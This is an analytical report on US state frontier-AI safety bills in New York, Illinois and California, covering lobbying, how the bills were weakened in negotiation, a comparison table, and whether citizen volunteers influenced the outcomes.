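New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, whatever their revenue. The bill required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

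After lobbying against the bill and losing, trade groups turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). New York's procedure helped them because Hochul had until the end of the year to act and could agree to sign the bill if its sponsors promised to pass specified changes, called chapter amendments, the following year.

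The most detailed spending record is for the American Innovators Network, a startup group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the group signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025. One paid for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions, social media and community outreach. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other bills. Some of the ads gave readers a form letter to send to Governor Hochul. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities, spent another $17,000 to $25,000 on ads, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

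A well-funded safety group could match these sums, which are small compared with the companies' federal lobbying budgets. Alphabet and Meta also directed much of their New York lobbying at bills like the RAISE Act, though how much they spent on that bill alone is unknown.

Opponents said that the bill would cost jobs and hurt startups. The trade group Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and was not urgent. Few startups spend $100 million on training, so the bill's threshold exempted most of them. Bores replied that a law was needed to offset AI companies' incentive to take shortcuts, and that the companies had not kept to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He had sent the largest companies a draft a year earlier, and some suggested detailed changes. He said that Californian venture capital groups suggested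 none and later paid to kill the bill.

The bill also had many supporters. In one poll, 84 per cent of New Yorkers favoured it. On 12 December more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign it without changes, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Earlier, 73 of the 79 letters to the legislature had supported it, though many came from organisations, companies and experts rather than individual volunteers.

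Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought in nearly $250,000, with AI experts and software engineers among the guests. Hochul later travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, the investor who had opposed SB 1047.

#### How Hochul rewrote it

Hochul's first proposal replaced the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The San Francisco Public Press reported this as a victory for the industry, which wanted matching state laws if it couldn't get a federal one. Hochul called the changes clarifications and presented the result as a national standard.

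The legislators recovered part of what they had lost. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Hochul had wanted to give companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but that the final version kept the 72-hour deadline. She also agreed to create an office to receive the reports. But the new definition of an incident left out thefts that had not yet hurt anyone, which made the short deadline less useful.

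The final law dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. Fines fell by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law now applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded developer with no sales could be exempt. "We could not get them to see our point of view," Gounardes said of Hochul's insistence on California's approach. He accepted the deal as a compromise and said he would try to fix the law later.

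Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025. Bores and Gounardes introduced the agreed amendments in January, the Senate passed them by 58 to 1, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Bores and Gounardes had written the stronger law, but refusing to sponsor its replacement would have broken the agreement that secured Hochul's signature.

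### Illinois in 2026

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires independent audits, a provision that SB 53 had lost. The law follows those in California and New York, but its annual audit requirement is the first in the country, according to Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of the Illinois bill. OpenAI said it wanted a consistent national standard aimed at the most capable models. The American Innovators Network called the audits expensive for startups and complained that Illinois was departing from a framework three states were supposed to share. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established standards. The Senate's Republican leader said that nothing in the bill's text would stop his next-door neighbour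 from being an auditor.

The bill's author, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, responded by keeping the audits and amending the details. The new text specified who could carry out an audit and what it should cover, protected companies' confidential information, and delayed a deadline from 2027 to 2028. It also clarified that the law created no civil liability. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that the state's emergency agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans requested the changes.

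Press accounts mention no volunteers, who would have had little time to act. Edly-Allen announced the bill on 13 May, the Senate passed it by 52 to 5 a week later, and it had cleared the legislature by 29 May. PauseAI tells volunteers to allow more time than that to get one meeting in Congress.

By mid-September Newsom had also signed legislation on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). But the legislators behind the three state laws did not think they had done enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes, Wiener, Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech, who carried the Illinois bill in the House, asked AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down. They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

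### The four bills compared

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main demands before weakening | Reasonable assurance against catastrophe, audits, new agency | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits from 2030 | Safety plans, 72-hour reports, no release of dangerous models | Published safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits |
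| Industry's position | Google, Meta and OpenAI against; Anthropic in favour after changes | Trade groups against; Anthropic in favour | Trade groups and investors against | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour; TechNet critical |
| Reported lobbying | Google: $10.7 million in one quarter, on over 30 bills | Anthropic: $200,000 | American Innovators Network: over $250,000 in contracts, over $100,000 in advertisements | No figure reported |
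| Citizens' contact | Over 4,000 calls to the governor, 7,000 signatures | Letter from advocacy groups | Letter from over 150 parents; 73 of 79 letters to legislators in favour | None reported |
| Main losses | New agency, stricter legal standard | Audits, larger fines, reports of harmless thefts | Release ban, 90% of fines, reports of harmless thefts | A later deadline; audits survived |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025; rewritten, March 2026 | Signed, July 2026 |

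"Harmless" in the table means only that nobody has been hurt yet.

### Did the volunteers make a difference?

SB 1047, the bill with the most recorded calls, is the only one that failed, while the bill with no recorded volunteers kept its audits. This doesn't show that volunteers are useless, because SB 1047 came first, would have required more than SB 53, and was opposed by three of the largest developers. Its sponsors also appealed for calls because they thought it was in danger. Studies of lobbying money have the same problem, since people tend to put more effort in where their prospects are poor.

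Company support fits the outcomes better. The bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed failed, while the bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported passed with audits. But companies are more likely to support a bill they find acceptable, so its contents may explain both their support and its success. Four bills in three states with Democratic governors are too few to tell which explanation is right.

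The effect of the volunteers' work on SB 1047 is also hard to separate from that of the paid sponsors' work. The campaign's organisers chose the targets, supplied the telephone numbers and recommended the days to call. Few of the 4,000 callers would have known whom to ring or when without the sponsors, who would have met legislators and quoted the polls even if no volunteers had taken part. Legislators who voted for the bill could have been responding to the volunteers, the sponsors, Anthropic or their own concern about AI.

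The sponsors could have tested whether constituents' calls changed votes by directing calls only to a randomly chosen half of the Assembly and comparing how the two halves voted. Bergan and Cole ran a similar experiment in Michigan and found an effect of 12 percentage points, which would be nine or ten votes in the 80-member Assembly. SB 1047 received 49 votes and needed 41, so an effect that large could have decided whether it passed. But the August appeal focused on two committee leaders, and nobody has measured what the calls achieved.

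### When were citizens least present?

Citizens were least involved when the wording of bills was being negotiated. In California, these negotiations took place around the Appropriations Committee, whose decisions on the suspense file are private. Professional advocates on the volunteers' side took part in the talks on SB 53, but ordinary constituents did not. The Assembly voted on the bill one week after the edits of 5 September, so a volunteer who needed a specialist to explain the new definition of an incident would have had only days to call a legislator about it.

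The floor votes were public, but citizens could influence little through them because all four bills passed easily and most of the important changes came before or after the votes. A legislator could accept the loss of the audits in SB 53 and still please the volunteers who had asked for an AI safety law by voting for it.

Many citizens appealed to the governors once the bills reached them, but they had no say over the text. More than 4,000 people called Newsom, who by then could only sign or veto SB 1047. Hochul could still negotiate changes, and did so privately with legislators after both chambers had voted. The parents' letter went out on 12 December, the day after Axios reported what was in her draft. Asking her to sign the bill unchanged was better than just asking her to sign it, because she could have signed it after replacing most of the text. A narrower request, such as keeping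 the duty to report stolen weights, would have given her less room to agree in general while rejecting specific provisions. But volunteers can make such a request only if somebody in the negotiations tells them in time that the clause is at risk.
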